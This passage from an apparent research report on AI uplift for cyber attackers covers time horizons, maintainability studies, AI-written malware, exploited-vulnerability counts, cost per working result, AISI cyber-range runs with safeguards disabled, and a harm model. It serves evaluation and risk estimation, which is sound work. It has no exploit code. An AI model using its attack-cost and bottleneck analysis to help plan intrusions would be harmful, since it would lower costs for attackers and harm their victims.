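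The reliability level adds further uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A 99% horizon might matter more to an attacker who gets only one chance, but METR doesn't report one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

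### From a horizon to hours saved

A time horizon describes a model working alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. It's tempting to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours saved, but the two can be far apart. Suppose a developer gives a 12-hour task to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, spends $c$ hours writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model fails. The expected saving is

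$$\text{hours saved} = p\,t - c = 0.5 \times 12 - c$$

If checking takes 1 hour ($c = 1$), the developer saves 5 hours on average, a speed uplift of 1.7. If it takes 6 hours, the developer saves nothing on average. Both results assume that the developer would have needed the full 12 hours and always notices when the model has failed.

The horizon can also understate the benefit. METR's long tasks are ones that people can't easily split, and a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. But a developer can divide a large program into parts that a model can handle, then connect and test them. VoidLink's detailed plans and coding rules suggest that its author worked this way. GPT-5's horizon, measured at a little over two hours a few months before VoidLink appeared, would have been a poor guide to how large a program a person could build with a model's help.

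Horizons are more informative about novices, because a novice gets nearly the full benefit of a model that can finish a task unaided. A horizon gives a rough idea of which tasks novices can now do with AI, but estimating uplift also requires measuring how many novices could do them without it.

For the same reason, a horizon suits a dangerous-capability evaluation much better than an uplift study. The evaluator wants to know what the model can do unaided, and horizons measured over time can give some warning before a model can do a task of concern.

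### Building software instead of breaking into it

Like the security trials, most of the hacking tasks in these studies are limited because the model attacks a prepared system and doesn't have to build or maintain a large program. A model's time horizon could be long for exploitation and short for building software, or the reverse.

METR's suite is in some ways closer to what VoidLink's developer did, because most of its tasks involve software engineering or machine learning. But METR scores these tasks automatically against clear criteria. It found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

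Epoch AI's MirrorCode comes closer to sustained building because models have to recreate existing programs from scratch. AISI describes one model using up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can decide what a program should do, and a model may have seen the original program in training.

Researchers could get a better baseline from the control group in the building trial proposed in the previous section. They could then give a model the same specification and hidden tests, let it work alone at several token budgets, and compare its results with those of the people who had AI. Repeating this for a range of building tasks would show whether a model's horizon predicts how much it helps a developer.

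## Whether the software works and survives defences

Hidden acceptance tests show whether a program works on the day somebody finishes it. An attacker may also need it to work a hundred times, on machines its developer has never seen, for months after defenders have found a copy. Software is capable if it has four properties, all of which researchers can test:

- It meets its specification.
- It works repeatedly and on varied systems.
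- Somebody other than the original developer can maintain and change it.
- It keeps working when defenders respond.

Few attackers need all four properties. Someone who only has to run a tool once, on one machine, can ignore maintenance. Researchers should therefore decide which properties matter before anyone writes code, when they choose the actor and the quality standard.

### Acceptance tests and repeated runs

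In the proposed building trial, one acceptance test might check whether the laboratory administration tool reports a full disk within a minute. Passing every test means little if the tests miss most possible faults. Researchers can estimate the share they miss by planting faults in a working program. If the tests catch only 12 of 20, they would probably pass many broken programs.

A program that passes once may still fail often. If it succeeds in all of $n$ independent runs, then at 95% confidence its true success rate could still be as low as

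$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten successes in a row are compatible with a success rate of 74%. Ruling out a rate below 95% takes 59 successes in a row. A computer can do these runs overnight, so they take little effort.

Runs on one machine are weak evidence about other machines. Suppose researchers run two tools 20 times on each of five versions of Linux. The first tool always works on four versions and never on the fifth, while the second works 16 times out of 20 on every version. Both succeed in 80 of 100 runs. If the second tool's failures are random, a second try raises its success rate to 96%, but the first tool still fails on one version in five. An average hides this difference, so researchers should report results for each system separately.

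### A change request for a second developer

A timed change request is a better test of maintainability if someone other than the original developer makes the change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with ordinary software. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI. A solution counted only if it passed the acceptance tests.

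The researchers recorded how long the second change took. They also graded the resulting code with a formula that deducts points for known signs of hard-to-read code, and measured how much of the program its own tests covered. They found no significant difference between programs started with AI and those started without it.

This is reasonable evidence against a large effect. The second phase had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 57% chance for 0.5 and 17% for 0.2, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If some of the others gave up because their code was hard to change, the recorded times leave out the worst cases. Many participants also took breaks, and the researchers had to use self-reported times for most of them.

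In the first phase, developers with AI took 30.7% less time at the median. This is weaker evidence about AI's effect, because developers worked with or without AI as they preferred instead of being randomly assigned.

The experiment dates from late 2024, and none of the participants gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. The second developers also had to work without AI, but an attacker maintaining AI-written code would probably use a model. A new study should randomly allow AI for half of the change requests. If code is hard for people to change but easy for a model, its developer depends on access to the model, which matters if an AI company can close the account.

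### AI-assisted code over several months

Testing a single code change can miss problems that accumulate over many changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it, using a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters.

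In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. A second analysis found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity had built up.

The rise in warnings may partly reflect growth, since a project with more code will have more warnings even if each line is as good as before. Complexity rose even after the researchers adjusted for how fast the projects were developing, which is better evidence of a decline in quality. The fading speed gain is harder to interpret, because some teams may have adopted Cursor at the start of a busy period.

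The two studies' results are compatible, because a developer can extend one small AI-assisted feature without trouble even though a project that absorbs such code for months becomes harder to work on. Other evidence is also mixed. Borg et al. describe a field experiment with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks a week. The share of successful builds fell at one company but not in the combined results. He et al. cite a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 proposed changes written with Claude Code. Acceptance shows that a change looked good enough at the time, but not whether it caused trouble later.

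These results all involve older AI tools, so the numbers may not apply to current models. The pattern He and colleagues found still matters for uplift studies, because a trial that ended after one month would have recorded the gain in speed and missed the slowdown. The slowdown would affect a group that maintains a large program for years, but not an attacker who uses a program briefly and discards it.

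### Blind ratings and Cohen's kappa

When experts grade code blind, as in the proposed building trial, at least two of them should rate each program separately. Researchers can then use Cohen's kappa to check whether the experts agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose two experts rate 40 programs as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Expert B: acceptable | Expert B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
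| **Expert A: acceptable** | 18 | 4 |
| **Expert A: unacceptable** | 6 | 12 |

1. They agree on 30 of the 40 programs, so the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.75.
2. Expert A accepts 22 programs (55%) and expert B accepts 24 (60%).
3. If their ratings were unrelated, they would still agree on a share $P_e$ of 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51.
4. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

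$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' kappa of 0.49 is far too low for anyone to rely on a single expert's rating.

Kappa can be low even when the experts usually agree, if nearly all the programs are good. Suppose both experts accept 36 of the 40 programs, and each rejects two that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the programs, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers should publish the full table as well as kappa.

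Raters can agree more closely if they settle definitions first. In *Echoes of AI*, four researchers separately read the same ten solutions, compiled a list of 15 features to look for, and then coded the solutions again. They judged their agreement satisfactory, but they had already discussed these ten solutions, so new ones would have been a harder test.

Two experts may agree perfectly about how hard code is to change and still be wrong, for example because they both dislike AI-written comments that state the obvious. Comparing their ratings with the times from the change request would show whether the ratings predict how long the code takes to change.

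### Testing against active defenders

Survival is the hardest property to test because it depends on the defenders as much as on the program. A backdoor can become useless without any change to its code once an antivirus company learns to recognise it. A survival score therefore needs the date of the test and a description of the defenders.

Researchers can use a cyber range, a simulated network isolated from real ones, to fix the number of defenders and their skill, tools and working hours. They would then run each program many times and record when it stops doing its job. Some programs will still be running when the exercise ends, so the survival curves used for unfinished attempts in a trial also apply here.

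How quickly a team can restore a program matters as much as how long the program lasts. The share of time for which it is available is

$$A = \frac{\text{average time working}}{\text{average time working} + \text{average time to restore}}$$

Suppose two teams' programs each last 10 days on average. If one team takes 10 days to restore its program and the other, using AI, takes one day, the first team's program is available 50% of the time and the second's 91%. A study that recorded only how long each program lasted would find no uplift.

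Very few organisations can safely run such tests with real offensive software. With a harmless program, researchers can disconnect a server or install a system update halfway through a test and see whether the program recovers. This measures robustness to accidents, which may be a poor predictor of whether the program survives people trying to remove it. Results from ranges without active defenders, such as AISI's results on its hardest simulated network, do not measure such survival either.

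### AI-written malware in real attacks

Security companies find some AI-written malware on their customers' machines. *APT36*, a Bitdefender report by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes a Pakistan-based hacking group that mainly targets the Indian government. The group uses AI to produce new malware variants daily, which the researchers call "vibeware".

Many of the programs were poor. One was supposed to steal passwords but could never send anything back, because its developers had left placeholder text where their server's address should have been. Others broke down once their logic became moderately complex. The group also kept using older, proven tools as a backup, which suggests it did not fully trust the new ones.

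Counting variants would credit the group with a new program every day, including the one that could never deliver its data. But having many variants can help an attacker. Most of the victims Schipor and colleagues identified had several of the programs on their machines at once. If each of five programs has a 30% chance of working and they fail independently, at least one works 83% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the programs share faults, which programs from the same model may well do. A better measure than the number of variants would be the number of machines on which at least one program worked.

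A case from May 2026 also shows why evaluators should test each property separately. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google found the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit worked, but the criminals' implementation mistakes probably hindered its use.

Evidence of this kind has two serious limits. The first is that security companies only see what somebody catches. Suppose attackers write 100 programs with AI, 80 poor and 20 good, and defenders catch half of the poor ones but only a tenth of the good ones. The defenders then have 40 poor programs and 2 good ones, so 95% of their collection is poor, compared with 80% of what the attackers wrote. Google acknowledges that its count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 covers only detected and disclosed cases.

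The second limit is that a finished program often contains no sign of how its developer wrote it. Google inferred AI's role in the May exploit from traces such as an invented severity score, and Bitdefender's evidence included data left by AI-based code editors and emojis in the programs' messages. Analysts would probably attribute a program without such traces to a human. Careless developers are more likely to leave traces, so the malware that analysts recognise as AI-written may be of lower quality than AI-written malware in general.

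### 100,000 vulnerabilities and 1,363 exploited ones

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker misuse software, and AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI, though APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to changes in how people report flaws.

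Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 newly exploited ones by the same date, about 1.4% of the number of new flaws. Microsoft's October release of fixes covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already exploited one of them (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

Published exploit code is no better as a measure. VulnCheck (2026) found that AI had helped increase the number of public exploits for 2025 flaws, but that much of the AI-generated code was fake or did not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's staff reject a supposed exploit on GitHub is that the project contains no exploit code.

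Attacks can increase even while the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, because if the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Counts from the US government's list of exploited flaws, VulnCheck and Google all show substantial growth, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports.

| Count of exploited flaws | Figures | Growth in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| US government list | Percentage only, compared with a year earlier | 37% |
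| Google | 127 in 2025; 141 from January to August 2026 | 67% |
| VulnCheck | 884 in 2025; 1,363 by 13 November 2026 | 78% |

The number of recorded flaws rose by 105% while exploitation, by that measure, rose by 37%, so a count of flaws would have greatly overstated the growth in exploitation. The gap is smaller by VulnCheck's own count and may be closing. Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. If the November figure uses the same definition, the rate has since risen from about 83 a month to about 195.

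The 1.4% also compares two different groups, because its numerator includes older flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026, while its denominator includes only new flaws. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published that year, and that share can still grow. Among flaws with evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days, so many flaws published this autumn have not had time to appear in the count.

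Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI, and concluded that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%. The comparison with 1.4% is also uneven, because all 14 cases come from the AI-found flaws, whereas the 1.4% includes attacks on older flaws.

Even a complete count of exploited flaws would not show how many attacks succeeded, because each flaw adds one to the total whether attackers use it against a single embassy or 10,000 websites.

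### A pass mark fixed in advance

Testing quality takes time, and part of it is subjective. Borg and colleagues needed 151 developers to study one feature and one later change, while counting lines of code takes seconds. An evaluator who combines tests, ratings and survival times into one score also has to decide how to weight them, and different weights could reverse the result.

Researchers can avoid the weights by fixing a pass mark before the trial. For example, a program might have to pass every hidden test, succeed in 59 consecutive runs on each of four systems, and allow a second developer to make a specified change within four hours. The trial then measures the hours or money each group needs to produce a program that passes, so quality needs no separate score. People still have to judge what counts as good enough, but they do so before they know which group the choice will favour.

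The choice can still change the answer a lot. AI may produce a nearly finished program quickly and then take a long time to get the last details right, as in this invented case:

| Pass mark | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of hidden tests | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| All hidden tests | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |

Researchers should therefore publish the times for several pass marks and say in advance which mark fits the actor they are studying. A lower mark may suit an attacker who can tolerate failures, and a higher one may suit an attacker who gets only one chance.

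The same approach works in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a model writes the program alone. Hidden tests and repeated runs are automatic, so an AI company can use them before every release. It could reserve the much slower expert ratings and defended ranges for models that pass the automatic tests.

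## Cost per working result

Once researchers have set a pass mark, they can calculate the cost per working result. This is everything an actor spends, including on failed attempts, checking and people's time, divided by the number of results that pass. Like hours per success in a trial, it combines speed and reliability in one number, but it also includes the fees for using a model. It applies whether a person, a model or both did the work.

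### Failed attempts and checking

Suppose a model run costs $50 and one run in four produces a working tool. An attacker needs four runs on average, which cost $200. Someone also has to check whether each run worked. If each check takes half an hour, at $100 an hour, checking adds another $200, and the cost per working result is $400, eight times the price of a single run.

The general formula is

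$$C = \frac{r + c}{p} + \frac{F}{N}$$

where $r$ is the price of a run, $c$ is the cost of checking it, $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, $F$ is one-off spending such as setting up the software that controls the model, and $N$ is the number of working results. The example assumes that $F$ is zero.

Limiting how much an attacker spends on each run can raise the cost per working result. If each run has $50 in other costs, and a $20 limit lowers the success rate to 5%, each working result costs $1,400. A $100 limit might raise the success rate to 50%, which would cut the cost to $300.

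To calculate uplift from cost, researchers also need the cost of the same result without AI. If the tool takes 40 hours to write by hand, it costs $4,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $400 using the model, an uplift of 10 times. But for an attacker whose time is worth $10 an hour, the tool costs $400 by hand and $220 with the model, an uplift of only about 1.8 times. The model performs equally well in both cases, so researchers should publish the hours and the assumed wage separately.

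A trial can supply both costs. In the invented eight-hour trial described earlier, people worked 26 hours per success without AI and 10.5 with it. At $100 an hour, that comes to $2,600 and $1,050. If each person in the AI group also used $50 of model time, that would add $100 per success, because only half of them finished, and the uplift would fall from about 2.5 to 2.3.

### DeepMind's basket of attacks

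Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that AI's main cyber risk is that it sharply cuts the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive. They proposed tracking this as economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical attacks. After analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, they chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, and divided them into phases.

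They then looked for bottlenecks, defined as phases that account for at least 10% of an attack's cost. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take for a Google expert of median skill to repeat, without AI, 13 well-known attacks such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The researchers converted the estimated days of work to dollars using a salary of $500,000.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
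|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious program) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came to do) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. By these figures, a model that made malware preparation free and did nothing else would cut the average cost of an attack by 36%, an uplift of about 1.6, no matter how many lines of code it wrote.

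The figures rest on few estimates. Two experts estimated the costs of seven of the attacks. For each of the other six, only one expert gave estimates and a second commented. One attack can also dominate an average. Leaving out the SolarWinds espionage operation lowers the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

The framework's final step is to calculate a "cost differential score" for each model, based on measures such as time saved, success rate and the skill a user still needs. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't do this. They reported how many challenges Gemini 2.0 Flash solved and included a heatmap illustrating where costs might fall. A solve rate can't replace the score because it omits the price of the attempts and what a person would charge for the same work.

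The solve rates are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 11 out of 50 overall, with success rates of 30% on malware development and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100% on the company's own exploitation challenges.

An evaluator could complete the score by estimating how far AI lowers the cost of each phase, then weighting the phases by their old shares, as a price index does. With a fixed basket, the index would understate the gain, because attackers would switch to the kinds of attack AI had made cheapest. Uplift on old tasks has the same bias. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which reduces the bias but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

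### RAND's $20 retest

Sperisen and colleagues gave the hacking exercises from RAND's earlier human trial to Claude Code, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each exercise in under an hour, and Anthropic's usage charges for all the exercises totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when processes stopped responding.

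The $20 doesn't include anyone's time. One hour of supervision at $100 would bring the total to $120, still far below the $800 that one trial participant's eight hours would cost at the same rate.

This is strong evidence that such exercises have become cheap to solve, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from replacing chatbots with agents, which can run commands themselves.

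One agent also built on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A real attacker might benefit in the same way from an earlier break-in. In a test, though, this makes the second model look cheaper than it is, so evaluators should restore the target to its original state before every run.

### The Zero Energy network

The best recent cost data come from Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but not into this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the costs in this table, which come from results the institute published on 1 December 2026.

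| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run cost 3.4 times as much. Calculating an exact cost per working result requires the mean cost, which could be higher than the median if a few runs were very expensive.

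Every completed Astra run succeeded, so there is no cost of failed runs to add to the $168 per working result. Twelve successes out of 12 are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, but that would only raise the cost to about $216.

The estimate is much less certain when a model succeeds in only some of its runs. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview needed about 1.7 runs per success and GPT-5.5 about 3.3, so GPT-5.5 would have been cheaper only if its runs cost less than half as much. With just ten runs, though, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which means it could need as many as 15 runs per success or as few as 1.5.

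The conditions of the Zero Energy test also affect what the $168 means. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same results from the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other conditions:

- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
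- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than the range showed. That is reasonable for capability, but a real attack could cost more than $168, because an attacker without the extra access would have to obtain it and a security team could interrupt the attack. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately, which would let it estimate the cost of each part of the attack.

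The $168, too, shows uplift only when compared with the cost of a human team breaking into the same network from the same starting point. Some press coverage instead compared the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building it.

### When the model does nearly all the work

RAND's retest and Zero Energy have something important in common: people contributed almost nothing to the result. When that happens, a novice's completion uplift is approximately

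$$U_{\text{novice}} \approx qm - b$$

where $m$ is the model's success rate alone, $q$ is the chance that the novice can start the model and recognise a good result, and $b$ is the novice's success rate without the model. On RAND's harder exercises, $b$ was close to zero. If anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve them, $q$ is close to 1 for those people, and their uplift is roughly the model's own success rate.

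An evaluator can test a model alone in a few days and get nearly the same result as a months-long trial. This test is less reliable for large programs, where a novice may not know what to ask for or notice that something is missing.

Choosing the baseline becomes harder because an attacker who can't use the newest model will often use another model instead of working by hand. The baseline $b$ should therefore include what other models and existing tools already offer. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's uplift depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It raised the observed success rate from zero to 100% over GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI says might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the newer model was 2.6 times cheaper and 2.8 times faster.

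Models that anyone can download are especially important for the baseline, because nobody can withdraw them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found, as AISI did, that GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6, one of the models RAND used, at cyber tasks. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help develop exploits. Opus 4.6 may therefore have offered attackers a large uplift over the available alternatives in February and very little by July, so an uplift figure needs a date as well as a baseline.

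The alternatives are weaker on harder tasks. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in an exploit development test published by NIST. But in 41 samples it never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. If those samples are representative, Kimi K3's true success rate is at most about 7%, so an attacker would need at least 14 attempts per success.

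Comparing each new model only with its rivals can hide a large total effect. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, and each of ten successive models raises the rate by 9 percentage points. Every company could truthfully report a small uplift over the previous model, even though the success rate had risen to 95%. Evaluators should therefore report two comparisons, one with no AI and one with the best alternative the attacker could obtain. A model that refuses to help, or that its maker offers only to approved customers, may not be a real alternative.

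### Falling prices

A low price per run does not guarantee a low cost per working result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A DeepSeek V4-Pro run is therefore about 70 times cheaper than a run with either Opus model.

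GLM-5.2 tended to stall around step 11 of the 32-step attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress. If none of a model's runs finish, its cost per working result can't be calculated, even if each run costs little.

AISI also compared costs on smaller tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
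| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

This is a much fairer comparison because the success rate is the same within each pair. But it covers only tasks the weaker model can solve reliably, so it doesn't show which model would be cheaper on hard tasks.

These figures also depend on the model developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that real computing costs may differ. Attackers may also pay different prices. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers using cheap open models and buying access to AI systems from illegal resellers.

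If an AI company halves its prices, the cost per working result falls even though the model is no more capable. Researchers tracking capability can remove this effect by counting tokens or keeping prices fixed. Estimates of how many attackers can afford an attack should use current prices, because a price cut does make the attack more affordable. Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing token counts, prices and the date.

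As runs get cheaper, human time also becomes a larger share of the total cost. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the price of a run from $50 to $1 lowers the cost per working result from $400 to $204. Almost all of that $204 is for checking, so a better automatic test would then save far more than another price cut.

Measuring cost can also reveal a change that completion uplift would miss. The National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with attackers gaining speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. It also said that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. If so, the share of attackers who could complete such an attack may hardly have changed, while the cost of each attack fell. This is the throughput uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish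 from capability uplift.

### Hidden development costs

A reported cost often covers only the final run and leaves out the preparation, which may include weeks spent writing instructions, building the software that controls the model and trying approaches that failed. If preparation takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, it adds $10,000 to the cost of a single working result, but only $100 to each of 100 results. Added to the $400 per result in the earlier example, that makes $10,400 for one result or $500 each for 100.

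The relevant figure depends on how often the actor can reuse the work and who paid for it. The National Cyber Security Centre attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available hacking frameworks, which were originally built for authorised security testing. An attacker who downloads one avoids most of the development cost. That saving comes partly from the framework, so researchers should include the same framework in the comparison without AI wherever it works without AI.

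For the same reason, nobody can calculate a reliable cost for VoidLink. The total would include the developer's time writing and revising the plans, the model charges, testing on different versions of Linux and any work on an earlier version. The recovered files contain some of what this work produced, but nobody has published the hours or the charges.

Researchers also need to define what counts as a result before calculating the cost per result. A program like VoidLink might count as one result if they are measuring the cost of building it, or as dozens if they are measuring the cost of each successful intrusion. For the cost per intrusion, they would have to add the cost of running the operations to the development cost, then divide the total by the number of successful intrusions.

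### Checking success outside a test

Checking a result costs almost nothing in a capture-the-flag challenge, because a computer only has to compare the submitted string with the hidden one. An evaluator can therefore run the model hundreds of times and count the successes automatically. This makes it practical to report cost per working result alongside success rates in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it also means the measured cost leaves out much of what an attacker would have to spend.

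A tool can also pass the attacker's own checks and then fail on the real target. If only 60% of the tools that pass also work on the target, the $400 in the earlier example becomes about $667 per working tool.

Failures can also be much more expensive outside a test. An attacker who succeeds one time in four fails three times for every success. If each failure alerts a defender and costs the attacker $1,000 in lost servers and access, the cost per success rises from $400 to $3,400. Halving the price of the model would then make little difference, while a more reliable model could save thousands of dollars.

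There is some evidence that staying undetected is now harder for models than breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of exploitation challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of evasion challenges, compared with 51% for the older model. If an attack required both exploitation and evasion, and Astra's success rates carried over to it, failures at evasion alone would nearly double the cost per successful attack.

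Irregular also observed no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but in AISI's tests the same model broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. The two organisations may define a hardened target differently, and AISI's setup error gave the model a head start. Whatever the reason for the difference, a cost measured on one target can't be assumed to apply to another.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though they acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive. Evaluators who run these tests should record how often the defenders stop the model and what the attacker loses each time, because both could affect the cost per working result more than the price of the model does.

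## From measured uplift to expected harm and safety thresholds

Faster or cheaper software development doesn't necessarily raise the harm from attacks by the same proportion. Suppose a ransomware group spends 12 weeks on each attack: 3 preparing software, and 9 finding a victim, breaking in and negotiating a payment. If AI lets the group prepare software three times as fast, each attack takes 10 weeks, and the group can launch 1.2 times as many attacks in the same period. Total harm could still more than triple if easier development allows many people to attack who couldn't before.

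The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in attacks where AI could give meaningful uplift. To estimate the harm from a gain at one bottleneck, researchers also need to know how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

### Harm as a product of four factors

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a model that combines these quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected economic damage per year from one kind of attack as

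$$H = N \times a \times p \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of actors, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $d$ is the damage from each success. An invented case shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 8 | 2 |
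| Probability of success | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$36 million** | **3.6** |

Faster software development would mainly increase the number of attempts, and only to the extent that development was the bottleneck. It could also increase the number of groups, if it let people build software they couldn't build before. The probability of success would rise only if attackers used the time they saved to make better software. The damage per success would probably stay the same, because it depends mostly on who the victim is and what the attacker does after getting in. If AI had doubled the number of attempts and changed nothing else, expected damage would have doubled to $20 million.

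Because the factors multiply, small increases in each can also produce a large increase in expected damage. A 30% rise in each of the four would multiply expected damage by 2.9.

### Nine scenarios and two benchmarks

Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They graded attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

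| Attacker level | Scenario | Estimated effect of 2025 AI on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Increase |
| 2 | Stealing and selling access to networks | Increase |
| 3 | Denial of service (flooding a website with traffic) | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease |
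| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Increase |
| 5 | Espionage | Decrease |

The researchers estimated a baseline for each factor, meaning its value without useful AI, from threat reports, police and government data, and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. One security expert reviewed each baseline. The data are weak because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often publish nothing.

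To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps, using the categories in MITRE's catalogue, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. If an attack has five steps with an 80% chance of success each, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If better malware, for instance, makes one step certain to succeed, the probability rises to 41%, an uplift of only 1.25 times.

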